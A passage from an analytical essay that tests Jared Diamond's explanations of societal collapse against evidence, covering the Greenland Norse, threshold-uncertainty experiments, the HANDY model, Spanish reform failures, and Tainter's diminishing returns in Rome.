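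Liu and colleagues found the same illusion with a statistical model that calculated, for each year, the probability that the record's typical level changed then. The model can treat a gradual rise in temperature as part of the spread around an average. A yes-or-no record has only a rate of freezing, so the model is more likely to treat a cluster of ice-free winters as a change in that rate.

The lake record therefore makes people more concerned by giving them a false impression of the shape of the change. It also contains less information, because it records a winter that barely froze the lake the same way as a bitterly cold one. The effect appeared even with the weakest trends, which had correlations with time of about 0.1. Over 80 years, a correlation below about 0.22 is less than two standard errors from zero, so people who saw little change in those temperature graphs were reading the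 evidence correctly.

However, people can apparently recognise a slow trend when they see 80 years of it on a graph. Those shown the temperature graphs gave an average rating of 6.6 out of 10, well above "not affected at all", although questions that mention climate change may encourage people to find it. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which many people in Florida could not detect five years of warming from experience. The formula suggests that they had little chance, because a trend must be about 0.6 standard deviations a year to stand out in five years.

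Liu and colleagues point out that their participants saw all the data in one sitting, whereas people normally experience one winter at a time. The experiments also measured opinions, not willingness to act. But a visible threshold may have helped people in the past who kept no records, because a lake that no longer freezes or a field that floods at high tide is easier to remember than an average. Anyone tracking AI's growing role in an economy will face the same choice between an accurate curve and a memorable threshold.

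### Distant managers

Diamond's third reason is that the people who manage a place may not live there. His example is a timber company based in Seattle, the largest private landowner in Montana, whose executives might not realise that weeds were overrunning their forests. He gives no evidence about what the executives knew, so the example does not test his explanation.

A distant observer who collects reports from many places can also detect a trend sooner, because averaging the reports reduces the local ups and downs. If 100 valleys have the same trend but independent weather, their average has a tenth of the noise of a single valley, and a trend of 0.02 stands out after about 11 years instead of 49. The advantage shrinks when the valleys share their weather. For example, if half of the yearly variation is common to all of them, the wait is still about 39 years.

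Climatologists are an extreme case of distant observers. The average global temperature varies by only about a tenth of a degree from year to year around its trend. By the formula, warming of 0.017 degrees a year becomes detectable against that variation after about 12 years, or somewhat longer in practice because warm years cluster. The farmer who relied on one valley would have needed most of a century to detect it.

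Distant managers are at a disadvantage only if nobody sends them reports or if the reports leave out what matters, as the US Forest Service's figures left out the build-up of fuel in forests.

### The Greenland Norse

The Norse settlers of Greenland faced all three problems at once. Diamond says they had difficulty recognising that the climate was gradually getting colder. They arrived from Iceland around 985 and farmed in two areas near the south-west coast, the Eastern and Western Settlements. Estimates of their peak population range from about 1,400 to 3,000. *The dahliagram*, a paper on diagramming the causes of past migrations, dates the end of the Western Settlement to between 1350 and 1400 and the end of the Eastern Settlement to around 1450. The last written record of the colony is of a wedding in 1408.

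The bones of the Norse Greenlanders suggest that they at least noticed the effects of a cooling climate. Seafood contains more of the heavier forms of carbon and nitrogen than food from the land, so the proportions in a skeleton indicate what the person ate. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* (Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues, 2018) reports that seafood rose from about 40 per cent of the diet in the eleventh century to about 80 per cent in the last phase of the settlement. The rise coincides with the cooling, which began in the mid-thirteenth century.

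The farmers adjusted in other ways too. Small and medium-sized farms stopped keeping pigs, and many poorer households replaced most of their cattle with hardier goats. Families wove thicker cloth, irrigated their hayfields and spread manure on them. From about 1300 people in both settlements relied more on harp seals, which migrate past the coast in herds. Jackson and colleagues also dispute the claim, which they attribute to Diamond, that the Norse ruined their own land. They found that soil erosion was much patchier than scholars often report and did little harm to hay production near the farms.

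The Greenlanders clearly noticed the shortages, but the bones do not show whether they noticed the trend behind them. A family that ran short of hay after a bad summer would kill more seals that year whether or not it believed that the climate was changing. Over four centuries, many such decisions could have doubled the share of seafood in the diet, a change of roughly ten percentage points a century that would hardly be noticeable in one lifetime.

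Researchers still disagree about what the climate trend was. *Prolonged drying trend coincident with the demise of Norse settlement in southern Greenland* (Zhao, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) examines mud from the bottom of a lake beside a former Norse farm. Certain bacteria change the make-up of their fats with temperature, which the researchers confirmed in this lake by trapping sediment there for three years. The fats in the older mud showed no sign of substantial cooling during the settlement. The wax of ancient leaves, which contains more heavy hydrogen when plants lose water in dry air, indicated a long drying trend that peaked in the sixteenth century.

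Zhao (2023), in *Drought may have prompted the Vikings' departure from Greenland*, argues that dry summers would have left too little hay to feed animals through the winter, and notes that a drought in 2008 halved the hay harvest in southern Greenland. According to Eos' *Evidence of Drought Provides Clues to a Viking Mystery*, the settlers arrived just after a fairly wet period, so the first generation may have taken unusually good conditions as normal. In Live Science's *Drought helped push the Vikings out of Greenland, new study finds*, one unconvinced scholar points out that several other records from Greenland do indicate cooling, and another objects that the lake study does not establish that the drying was severe enough to reduce grass growth much.

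Either cooling or drying would have meant less hay and more seal, so the change in diet cannot show which trend was at work. Modern researchers with laboratories cannot agree on the answer, so the farmers are unlikely to have identified it. The cause could matter for the remedy. Jackson and colleagues explain that manure helps grass in a mild climate, but in Greenland it made the soil hold more water, which froze in winter, thawed late in spring and shortened the growing season. Farmers who blamed poor hay on tired soil and added manure may have made the problem worse.

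A growing ice sheet can raise the sea level along its own coast. It pulls the sea towards it by gravity and presses down the land beneath it, so the local sea level rises even though the growing ice takes water out of the ocean. *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment* (2023) models this effect and estimates that the sea rose about 3 metres during the Norse settlement, or about 20 centimetres in a generation, and flooded 204 square kilometres. Nobody in medieval Greenland could have worked out the cause, but a family whose lowest meadow had become a salt marsh could move uphill without knowing why the sea was rising.

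The Greenlanders were probably least able to perceive the changes in Europe. They needed European iron and paid for it partly with walrus ivory. *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic* (Ruiz-Puerta, Jarrett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Greenlanders had a virtual monopoly on Europe's ivory from the early twelfth century to the mid-fourteenth, and that exports peaked around 1250. The paper uses DNA to trace 31 walrus finds to particular herds. Two of the 11 finds from before 1120 came from the North Water, an area of open sea between north-west Greenland and Canada, compared with 14 of the 20 later finds.

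Only large ships could reach the distant walrus grounds, and the voyage took about 30 days out and about 15 back. The hunters may have gone so far because they had depleted the nearer herds, though they still took some walrus close to home. They may also have obtained part of the ivory by trading with Inuit hunters. If the nearer herds were shrinking, the longer voyages would have hidden the decline from buyers, because ivory kept arriving. The voyages took workers away from the farms at home in summer, when, according to Jackson and colleagues, the farms needed the most labour.

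Meanwhile the Greenlanders were losing their market. By 1400 European traders could get walrus products from the Barents Sea through Russia. After the Black Death and the union of the Scandinavian crowns in 1397, power shifted from Norway to Denmark, whose kings and merchants cared more about the Baltic. The Greenlanders had no timber for ocean-going ships and depended on visitors, so they would have learned of these changes mainly from the absence of ships. This reverses Diamond's case of distant managers who cannot see the damage in the place they control, because the people who bore the damage in Greenland could not see the decisions that caused it.

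The timing of the colony's end leaves some doubt about how much the ivory trade mattered. *Ancient DNA reveals the chronology of walrus ivory trade from Norse Greenland* cautions that DNA alone cannot explain why trade patterns changed, and that the finds reveal less about how the colony ended. Even a Greenlander who understood everything would have had few choices. The Thule Inuit, who had spread south to the edge of the Norse settlements by the fourteenth century, lived well in the cold with kayaks, harpoons and skin clothing. The Norse exchanged objects with them but never took up the harpoon. Jackson and colleagues suggest that Norse children learned their skills on the farm, and that this knowledge left little room for a way of life without one. For generations, the Norse responded to the shortages they saw by hunting more and adjusting how they farmed. The archaeology documents this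 limited response more than it documents blindness to the weather.

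## Perceiving a threat and not acting

The Greenland Norse adjusted to the shortages they saw, but in Diamond's third failure, people see a problem and do not try to solve it. Diamond suspects that this is the most common of the four failures, and he finds it the most surprising. In some cases, he argues, a few people benefit from a problem, so it is rational for them to leave it alone, however much it harms everyone else. In others, inaction harms everybody, and people fail to act because of their values, their short-sightedness or their refusal to think about something unbearable.

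To place a case in this category, a historian has to show that people knew about the threat and explain why they didn't act. Explaining the inaction is harder, because people seldom write down their reasons for doing nothing. Researchers can use experiments and models to test whether a motive is strong enough to cause inaction, but not whether it did so in a particular society.

### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

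The people who profit from a harmful state of affairs are usually few, and their profits are large, certain and immediate, while the many who lose would each gain only a little, and only later, from ending it. If ten firms each make a million dollars a year by polluting a river, and five million people downstream each lose four dollars a year, the public loses twice as much as the firms gain. Yet each firm would gladly spend $100,000 to keep polluting, while hardly anyone downstream would give up an afternoon to save four dollars.

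Diamond gives the example of mining in Montana, which had no law requiring companies to clean up after a mine until 1971. Companies therefore dumped waste containing copper and arsenic into rivers and ponds. After the law passed, they found they could extract the valuable ore and declare bankruptcy before the clean-up began, and taxpayers have had to pay billions of dollars for the clean-up. The public noticed the problem and legislated, so this is not quite a failure to try, but the companies had a stronger incentive to look for a gap in the law than anyone else had to close it.

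A slow-moving threat makes the imbalance worse because many of the people it harms are not yet born. Diamond describes logging companies that lease tropical forest, cut it all down and move on to the next country, leaving the damage to a generation that cannot vote or complain.

People also give less weight to a harm that will come later, even when they will suffer it themselves. Economists discount future gains and losses because money invested today earns interest. At 5 per cent a year, a loss that arrives in 50 years counts for about an eleventh as much as the same loss today, and one that arrives in 100 years for less than a hundredth. Likewise, the owner of a forest whose timber grows by 2 per cent a year makes more money by felling it and investing the proceeds at 5 per cent. After 30 years the standing timber would be worth 1.8 times its present value, and the investment 4.3 times.

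Diamond puts this short-term focus among the irrational causes, but one of his examples is hard to call irrational. Poor fishermen on tropical reefs use dynamite and cyanide, knowing that this destroys their livelihood, because their children need food today. A forest owner would respond to a tax on felling, but these fishermen need another source of food. Diamond's evidence about governments is weaker. A friend with connections in Washington told him that the leaders who took office after the 2000 election discussed only problems that could become disasters within 90 days.

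### The commons and the uncertain danger point

A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody controls, such as fish in the open sea. Each fisherman can reason that someone else will catch any fish he leaves, so he loses the fish without protecting the stock. Diamond adds the condition that there is no effective regulation. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had run shared pastures and irrigation channels for centuries under rules they made and enforced themselves. Anyone who blames a collapse on overuse of a commons therefore has to show that the society had no such rules, or that they had stopped working.

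Groups can fail to prevent a catastrophe even when everyone has a reason to avoid it. In an experiment with real money, published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups still cooperated when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, but that cooperation broke down when they did not know where the danger point lay. A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), measured how much uncertainty about the danger point it takes for cooperation to break down.

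The players were 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each began with €31, including a €20 reserve that they could not spend. With the remaining €11 they could buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever bought it. A cheap chip therefore cost its buyer a net 5 cents but earned the group 50 cents, which created a commons problem. If the group bought fewer chips than the danger point required, the catastrophe occurred and every member lost €15.

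Some groups knew that the danger point was exactly 150 chips. If every player bought an equal share of 15 chips, each spent €6, got back €7.50 and went home with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each went home with €16. Other groups knew only a range, such as 140 to 160, and a computer picked the danger point at random from that range after they had made their choices.

Suppose a group is about to buy enough chips to be safe even at the top of the range. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves 95 cents, the price of the chip minus the 5 cents she would get back from it. If the range is ten chips wide, she raises the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which costs her €1.50 on average. If it is 20 chips wide, she raises the risk by only 5 points, which costs her 75 cents, so she gains by holding back. The saving equals the average loss when the range is about 15.8 chips wide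 (€15 divided by €0.95). Beyond that width, every player has the same reason to hold back, and the group fails.

The results closely matched this prediction. Barrett and Dannenberg ran ten groups under each condition, and players announced a pledge before buying any chips.

| Danger point | What happened to the ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the catastrophe | 98% |
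| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None was safe, and one cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

Instructions, test questions and practice rounds had made sure that all the players understood the danger. Even with the widest range, each would have finished with €30 if everyone had bought every chip they could. Most bought only the ten cheap chips or none.

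Cooperation was probably harder in the game than in history because the players were anonymous, played for real only once and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where the danger point is uncertain, countries need ways to enforce an agreement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that some cooperation remains under uncertainty, with groups facing an uncertain danger point doing more than groups facing no danger point.

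Slow-moving threats usually have danger points that nobody can locate. The people of a wooded island could not know how many trees they needed, a government cannot know how much debt it can carry, and nobody knows how far people could hand decisions to competing AI systems before they lost the ability to take them back. Better measurement helps only if it narrows the range of possible danger points enough. In one experiment, narrowing that range from 100 chips to 20 did not save a single group.

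### Rulers who can escape the harm

Elite insulation is the ability of decision-makers to escape, for a time, the harm their decisions cause. Diamond's American examples are rich people who live in gated compounds and drink bottled water, and the executives of the energy company Enron, who looted it and expected to get away with it. He contrasts them with the Dutch. Much of the Netherlands is polder, land below sea level that dikes and pumps keep dry. Dutch friends told him that rich and poor live side by side on the polders, so if the dikes burst, everybody drowns. Nearly 2,000 people drowned in the flood of February 1953, and the country then spent billions on stronger barriers.

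The polders are weaker evidence than they seem that leaders act on dangers they share with everyone else. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water agency, had warned for more than a decade before the 1953 flood that many dikes in the south-west were too low. The war and the cost of rebuilding afterwards delayed the work. Dutch leaders put off dealing with the danger until after the flood, though their own exposure may help explain how thoroughly they acted then.

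### A model of elites, commoners and nature

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, turned elite insulation into mathematics. They started from the equations that ecologists use for wolves and rabbits, with people as the predator and nature as the prey, then split the people into two classes and gave them a store of wealth. The model follows four quantities, the numbers of commoners (C) and elites (E), the stock of nature (N) and the stored wealth (W):

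- dC/dt = (births − deaths among commoners) × C
- dE/dt = (births − deaths among elites) × E
- dN/dt = γN(λ − N) − δCN
- dW/dt = δCN − sC − κsE

Nature regrows at a rate set by γ, up to a maximum of λ. Only commoners work, and each uses up nature at a rate set by δ. Their output goes into the store, from which each commoner draws a subsistence wage, s, and each member of the elite draws κ times as much.

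The delay arises because the model cuts everyone's ration in proportion when the store falls below a critical level, which depends on how many people it has to feed. Commoners live at subsistence, so any cut raises their death rate, from 1 per cent a year towards a famine rate of 7 per cent. Elites who normally receive 100 times subsistence can lose 99 per cent of their income before they go hungry. With the model's usual birth rate of 3 per cent, commoners start to decline once the store falls below two-thirds of the critical level, while elites keep multiplying until it falls below two-thirds of 1 per cent of that level.

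Motesharrei and colleagues suggest that a "buffer of wealth" helps to explain why Roman and Maya elites seem to have been oblivious to the course they were on. Anyone who raised the alarm would also have met the objection that the system had worked for centuries.

In one run of the model, the commoners used nature at exactly the rate that would support the largest population in an equal society. The elite began as a thousandth of a person and the commoners as 100 people. For about 500 years the result looked the same as in a society with no elite. But an elite that grows by 2 per cent a year becomes about 20,000 times larger in 500 years. It eventually drained the store of wealth. The commoners starved and then the elite did, although nature was still plentiful. The collapse came more than 400 years after wealth had peaked. The model can also produce a collapse without inequality. A society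 with no elite collapsed permanently when its workers used nature at 5.5 times the rate that supports the largest population.

The World Socialist Web Site (2014) objected that a single formula for why societies fail ignores history and oversimplifies, especially for modern capitalism. Motesharrei and colleagues had partly conceded this by presenting their model as a tool for thought experiments, not as a description of particular societies. However, they still assign Rome, the Maya and Easter Island to types of collapse.

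A more specific problem is that nobody in the model makes decisions. The inequality factor, κ, stays fixed throughout each run, so the elites could not change course even if they saw the famine coming. Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and planned to let κ vary in later versions. The model can be used to calculate how long wealth would shield an elite from the harm, but it cannot explain why the elite fails to act, because that inaction is built into it.

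Their advice for avoiding collapse also looks less attractive in detail. They found that an unequal society could survive if elites consumed only ten times as much as commoners and the two classes had suitable birth rates. The birth rate they chose for commoners was 6.5 per cent a year. Deaths equal births in a stable population, so commoners would also die at 6.5 per cent a year, close to the famine rate, and live about 15 years on average. By the model's equations, commoners would live on a twelfth of a subsistence wage.

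### Kemp's history of dead states

Unlike the HANDY model, Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on historical evidence. Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses two databases, the Seshat Global History Databank and the Mortality of States, which together cover hundreds of states and empires. He calls societies in which one group dominates the rest "Goliaths", and argues that they arose where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving.

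According to Publishers Weekly's 2025 review of *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp attributes societal breakdown to "diminishing returns on extraction". Elites compete for a limited number of high positions, and their rivalry leads to coups, rebellions, mismanaged resources and an inability to respond to environmental problems. Tainter also writes of diminishing returns, but in his theory returns fall because each new problem takes more resources to solve, whereas Kemp blames rulers who take too much.

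The average state in Kemp's data lasted 326 years, according to a passage from Kemp's book quoted in *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025). Empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average. Lifespans ranged from four years for one Chinese dynasty to more than 1,000 for Byzantium.

These figures fit the idea that large, unequal states are fragile, but they cannot establish the cause. Governing a huge territory by messengers on horseback is difficult however fairly its rulers behave. Most of the states also ended with a change of rulers, after which life went on, and Kemp distinguishes this from collapse. Start and end dates also cannot show whether the rulers saw the trouble coming, so Kemp has to rely on the histories of individual societies for that.

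Reviewers have praised the book more than they have tested its claims. Publishers Weekly called it brilliant. Kilian found its arguments heavily documented and generally persuasive, but thought its value might lie less in its absolute accuracy than in its power to change how readers see the world. The *Irish Times* placed it in the genre of the great unifying theory and called its portrait uneven.

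Kemp argues that ordinary people often lived better after a collapse, and that they ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. If so, the elites had the most to lose, and their wealth insulated them only by postponing the loss. A king has much less reason to prevent trouble he expects in his great-grandson's time than trouble he expects in his own reign, so insulation should matter most for the slowest threats.

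### Attachment to what people have already built

Some people resist change because the status quo is part of who they are. Diamond says that Montanans have been slow to deal with the damage from mining, logging and ranching because those industries were once central to the state's economy and became part of its pioneer identity. He also blames religion for much of the deforestation of Easter Island, where people felled trees to move and raise their statues, but this claim relies on a disputed account of the island's history.

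A related motive is the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of what has already been spent on it. Money and labour already spent cannot be recovered, so a rational choice depends only on future costs and benefits. In *Sunk-Cost Effects Made Ancient Societies Vulnerable to Collapse* (2003), the ecologists Marco Janssen and Marten Scheffer and the archaeologist Timothy Kohler proposed that this error made some ancient societies slow to leave places that could no longer support them. They added that they were "not peddling a new universal theory".

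Their argument needs a resource that can fail suddenly. Baller, in *Sunk-Cost Effects and Vulnerability to Collapse in Ancient Societies*, gives the equation for it:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − cHR/(R + h) + i

R is the local resource, which grows at a rate of up to g towards a maximum of K. H is the number of people per unit of land, c is the most one person can consume, and h is the resource level at which each person consumes half of that. The last term, i, is whatever the settlement receives through trade or from neighbours.

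In an illustrative case with g, K and c equal to 1, h equal to 0.2 and i equal to 0, the resource settles at 0.8 when H is 0.2. As the settlement grows, the resource shrinks smoothly to 0.4 when H reaches 0.36. If H rises any further, the resource falls to zero and does not recover until H drops below 0.2. At H = 0.36, food per head has fallen by only a sixth, from 0.80 to 0.67, because people can still gather most of what they need from a half-depleted landscape. H never reaches 0.36 if people leave as soon as their food drops by a tenth, but it passes 0.36 if they tolerate a drop of a fifth because they cannot bear to abandon their houses.

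Janssen and colleagues drew archaeological evidence from the Pueblo people who lived around Mesa Verde, in what is now the south-western United States, before the Spanish arrived. Some lived in hamlets and others in villages, where they had invested far more in building. When resources grew scarce, the villages outlasted the hamlets, as the sunk-cost effect would predict.

But rational people would also have stayed longer in the villages. A good stone house continues to provide shelter, and anyone who leaves has to build another, so its future value is a sound reason to stay. Villagers may also have been safer from attack, or better able to share food in a bad year. Sunk costs would be a more convincing explanation if people had kept putting new work into land that was visibly failing.

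Eighteen years after co-writing the original paper, Kohler was still investigating whether sunk-cost behaviour occurred at Mesa Verde. In *Maize, Construction, and Population Changes*, Bird, Bocinsky and Kohler (2021) set out to compare the area where maize could grow around Mesa Verde with estimates of population. They planned to use tree-ring dates from building timber to check whether people maintained or even increased construction as the maize land shrank. Their conference abstract describes the method but gives no results.

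### Denial

Diamond's last explanation is psychological denial, in which people suppress a perception because it is too painful. His main example is a narrow valley below a high dam. He says that when pollsters ask residents how much they worry about the dam bursting, concern rises the closer people live to the dam, but begins to fall a few miles from it and reaches zero directly below it.

He does not name the pollsters, the dam or the year, and no published survey matching his description has turned up. Even if the pattern is real, denial is only one possible cause. People who fear the dam may have moved away or never moved in. Those who live beside it may work there, see engineers inspecting it every week, or have grown used to it, as Twitter users in the study by Moore and colleagues stopped remarking on unusual weather. Pollsters could separate some of these explanations by asking people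 when they came to the valley and what they thought of the dam at the time.

Diamond also mentions Jews and others who denied the growing evidence of the Holocaust during the Second World War. The German authorities lied to their victims about where the trains were going, and most had no means of escape, so it is hard to separate what people refused to believe from what they had no way to know. Of the causes of inaction Diamond lists, denial has the least evidence, and he says only that it "seems likely" to affect groups as well as individuals and "may" explain some collapses.

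### The Spanish arbitristas

Spain in the early seventeenth century is useful for comparing these explanations because Spaniards diagnosed their country's decline in print while it was happening. Contemporaries called these writers arbitristas, a derogatory term from *arbitrio*, an expedient, usually one for raising money. In a story published in 1613, Cervantes mocked an arbitrista who wanted every subject between the ages of 14 and 60 to fast on bread and water once a month and give the king the savings.

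Other writers deserved more attention. In 1600 Martín González de Cellorigo, a lawyer at the royal law court in Valladolid, published a memorandum on how to restore the state. Plague had been spreading since 1596 through Castile, the largest of the Spanish kingdoms, and killed perhaps half a million people, but Cellorigo thought Spain had deeper problems. He argued that silver from the Americas had led Spaniards to mistake money for wealth, and that people with savings put them into government bonds and private annuities instead of farms and workshops. This left the country with hardly anyone between rich and poor. He wanted the government to favour people who farmed, traded and made things. In 1619 Sancho de Moncada, a theologian at Toledo, blamed foreign manufactures instead, and proposed banning their import and the export of Spain's raw materials.

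The Council of Castile, the kingdom's main governing body, had reached a similar conclusion. In February 1619 it reported to Philip III that Castile was losing population, largely because of excessive taxes. It recommended lower taxes, fewer royal gifts, limits on luxury and the return of nobles from the court to their estates. By then Spain's rulers almost certainly knew about the problem.

Philip IV came to the throne in 1621, and his chief minister, the Count of Olivares, took up much of this programme. John Elliott describes the reforms in his biography *The Count-Duke of Olivares* (1986). In 1622 and 1623 the government proposed to cut the number of municipal offices by two-thirds and set up a network of public banks. It also wanted to abolish the *millones*, a hated tax on wine, meat, oil and vinegar, and have towns and villages pay directly for soldiers. New laws against luxury banned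 items such as the large starched ruff.

Most of this needed the cooperation of the Cortes, Castile's parliament, to which a few cities sent deputies. The town councillors of those cities had often bought their offices and could leave them to their heirs, and most of the deputies were drawn from this group. Olivares was therefore asking the people who stood to lose most to approve the plan. They resisted, and the government, which depended on the Cortes for money, gave way. The banks never opened and the *millones* stayed. The luxury laws lasted a few weeks. In March 1623 the Prince of Wales arrived in Madrid unannounced to court the king's sister, and the court suspended the rules to entertain him in style. Only the ban on ruffs had a lasting effect.

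Olivares also tried to spread the cost of defence, which fell mostly on Castile. In 1626 he proposed a Union of Arms to the parliaments of Aragon, Valencia and Catalonia. It was to be a reserve of 140,000 men, with a fixed quota from each of the king's territories. Aragon and Valencia offered much less than he asked, and the Catalans refused. This resembles the commons problem, since each territory was better off if the others paid. But the Catalans also had laws that restricted military service outside their borders, and they had little say in the wars they were supposed to join. Olivares's later attempts to make them contribute helped set off the Catalan revolt of 1640.

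He also obstructed his own reforms. A truce with the Dutch, who had rebelled against Spanish rule in the 1560s, ran out in 1621, and the new government went back to war, which made it almost impossible to lower taxes. Ministers argued for the war because they believed that defeat in the Netherlands would invite attacks on Italy, the Americas and Spain itself. They may have been wrong, but they were trying to prevent future losses. The sunk-cost effect, which seems an obvious explanation after half a century of fighting, would have meant continuing because of what the war had already cost.

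Conflict of interest fits Castile best, whereas denial does not fit because Castilians published so much about their country's decline. The conflict reached beyond the town councils. The bondholders whom Cellorigo criticised drew their interest from the king's taxes, so the tax cuts that the Council of Castile wanted would have put their income at risk. The reformers' disagreements also made resistance easier, because a councillor who wanted to keep his office could agree that Castile was in trouble and support another reformer's remedy.

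## Acting and failing as solutions cost more

The Cortes stopped most of Olivares's reforms before they began. In Diamond's fourth failure, by contrast, a society acts on a problem but does not solve it. Tainter's theory describes one way this can happen, in which each solution leaves fewer resources for the next. The growing use of resources is itself a slow-moving threat, because each increase is small and meets an immediate need. Tainter (2006) points out in *Social complexity and sustainability* that its effects are therefore hard to perceive, especially over short periods.

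### How solutions become a burden

When societies add a garrison, an irrigation canal or a tax office to solve a problem, the addition often works, and people can make it quickly because it builds on what already exists. But someone has to feed the soldiers and officials and keep the canal clear, which before fossil fuels mostly meant that people worked harder.

People first use the solutions that take the fewest resources. In northern Greece, an extra hour of work yielded about 15 times as much on land farmed for 200 hours per hectare a year as on land farmed for 2,000 hours. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers extended their season into winter, fed their cows better and improved hygiene. Each cow gave 50 per cent more milk, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent.

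Additions also tend to stay and to create more work. Tainter borrows an example from the economist Mancur Olson: officials write a tax rule, lobbyists find a loophole, officials close it, and the lobbyists look for another. Each round needs more specialists on both sides. Some spending becomes an entitlement. Julius Caesar found 320,000 people receiving free grain in Rome and cut the number to 150,000, but it soon rose to about 200,000. In the 270s the emperor Aurelian gave out bread instead of flour and sold pork, salt and wine at reduced prices.

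Eventually, much of the effort only keeps things as they were. Tainter gives the example of a population whose harvests drop below about 2,000 calories per person per day. It sets up an administration to organise farming, and food returns to 2,000 calories, but people now also have to support the administrators. Societies cannot stop adding solutions once they reach the best balance of costs and benefits, because new problems keep arising. Farmers in a crowded country cannot spread out when food runs short, as hunter-gatherers can.

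As returns fall, a society loses both its reserves and the loyalty of its members. When taxes rise while roads decay and the frontier becomes less secure, regions and villages may decide they would do better alone.

Tainter's best evidence about reserves is that Rome survived large shocks when it was young but succumbed to smaller ones later. It recovered from its defeats by the Carthaginian general Hannibal in the late third century BC. Its defeat at Hadrianople in AD 378 was smaller relative to its size and wealth, but weakened it badly. The invasions of the first decade of the fifth century were also smaller than those Rome had defeated in the late third century AD. However, early Rome could call up its own farmers and those of its allies, while the later empire relied on a paid standing army. This may explain the difference just as well as falling returns do, although Tainter could reply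 that a standing army is a form of complexity.

A society can escape falling returns for a while if it finds a new source of energy. Ancient states usually did this by conquering their neighbours, and industrial ones by burning coal and oil. New technology, perhaps including AI, can have the same effect, but Tainter expects returns to start falling again afterwards.

### The curve in numbers

Tainter draws his curve without units, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose complexity, C, brings a total benefit of B = 20C − C², and maintaining each unit of complexity uses up 4 units of the same benefit.

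| Complexity (C) | Total benefit (B) | Benefit per unit of complexity | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 15 | 20 | 55 |
| 8 | 96 | 12 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 15 | 75 | 5 | 60 | 15 |

The benefit from each extra unit falls from the start, but it exceeds the cost until C reaches 8. Falling marginal returns are therefore no reason to stop growing, let alone to collapse. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) also says that falling returns do not cause a collapse on their own.

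Now suppose that a war requires 30 units. At a complexity of 8, the society has 34 left afterward. At a complexity of 15, the same war leaves it 15 short.

If the society falls back from 15 to 5, it loses no benefit, because B is 75 at both levels. Its costs drop from 60 to 20, which leaves enough to fight the war. In this sense Tainter, in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, calls collapse "a rational, economizing process". He points out that the Germanic kingdoms that replaced the Western Roman Empire resisted invaders such as the Huns and Arabs better than the late empire had, while paying for smaller armies and administrations. He also cites evidence that North Africa became more prosperous under its Vandal conquerors and declined again when Emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

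The example leaves out the cost of getting from 15 to 5. A population that has grown up with a complex system may depend on it for food, as Rome depended on imported grain. Tainter accepts that collapse is clearly a disaster for people who cannot produce their own food. He is less sure about the Maya, whose cities lost most of their people, because archaeologists do not know how many died and how many moved away.

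The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins is much more pessimistic about the Roman case. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), he describes how good pottery and tiled roofs, which had reached ordinary farms, became rare in much of the West. Even if some survivors paid less tax and ate better, as Kemp argues, they may still have lost goods that only a large trading economy could provide.

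### Rome: conquests that paid once

Rome's conquests at first brought in far more than they cost. After the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia in 167 BC, they stopped taxing themselves. In 130 BC they annexed the kingdom of Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, and the state's budget rose from 100 million to 200 million sesterces. Pompey's conquest of Syria in 63 BC raised it to 340 million. Caesar took so much from Gaul that the price of gold fell by 36 per cent.

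A conqueror can loot a treasury only once but has to guard the province every year afterwards. Rome's first emperor, Augustus (27 BC–AD 14), kept 25 legions and paid each legionary 900 sesterces (225 denarii) a year. If a legion had about 5,000 men, their basic pay came to about 112 million sesterces, more than a fifth of Rome's annual income of about 500 million, and that excludes officers, auxiliary troops and pensions. By then Rome had taken most of the rich lands around the Mediterranean. The remaining lands were poor and remote, like Britain, or belonged to the Persian Empire, which could fight back. Tainter thinks that revenue from Britain probably never covered the cost of conquering it.

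But returns did not fall steadily from then on. Tainter's own figures show the state's income rising to between 1,200 million and 1,500 million sesterces under Vespasian (69–79). When Antoninus Pius died in 161, he left a surplus of 675 million denarii, about two years' income at Vespasian's level, which his successor, Marcus Aurelius, used up. A plague that began in 165 or 166 killed as much as a quarter to a third of the people in some areas, while Germanic peoples attacked across the northern frontier. Marcus Aurelius auctioned palace valuables, imposed new taxes and put more base metal in the coinage.

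The silver content of the coins shows how often emperors ran short of money. Tainter takes the first four figures below from a 1958 study by the historian Sture Bolin. The last is for the antoninianus, a coin that the emperor Caracalla introduced and declared to be worth two denarii.

| Emperor | Reign | Silver in the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nero | 54–68 | 91.8% |
| Trajan | 98–117 | 85.4% |
| Marcus Aurelius | 161–180 | 76.2% |
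| Septimius Severus | 193–211 | 58.3% |
| Gallienus | 260–268 | under 5% |

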